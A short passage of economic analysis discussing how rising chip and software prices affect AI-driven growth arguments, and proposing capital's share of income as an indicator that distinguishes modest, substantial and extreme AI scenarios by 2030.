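Carollo and colleagues report that memory chips and software have recently become more expensive, by enough to raise overall inflation, whereas Nordhaus's argument requires prices to fall. Chip prices may fall again when production catches up with demand. Until then, higher prices limit how many AI workers a given investment can buy.

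Capital's share of income may be the most useful indicator to follow, because it differs so much between the scenarios. It rises by less than one percentage point by 2030 in the modest scenario, by 4 points in the substantial one and by 15 in the extreme one. A rise of 4 points would nearly match the fall in labour's share over the four decades after 1980. A change of one or two points would be harder to interpret, since profits also rise in ordinary booms.
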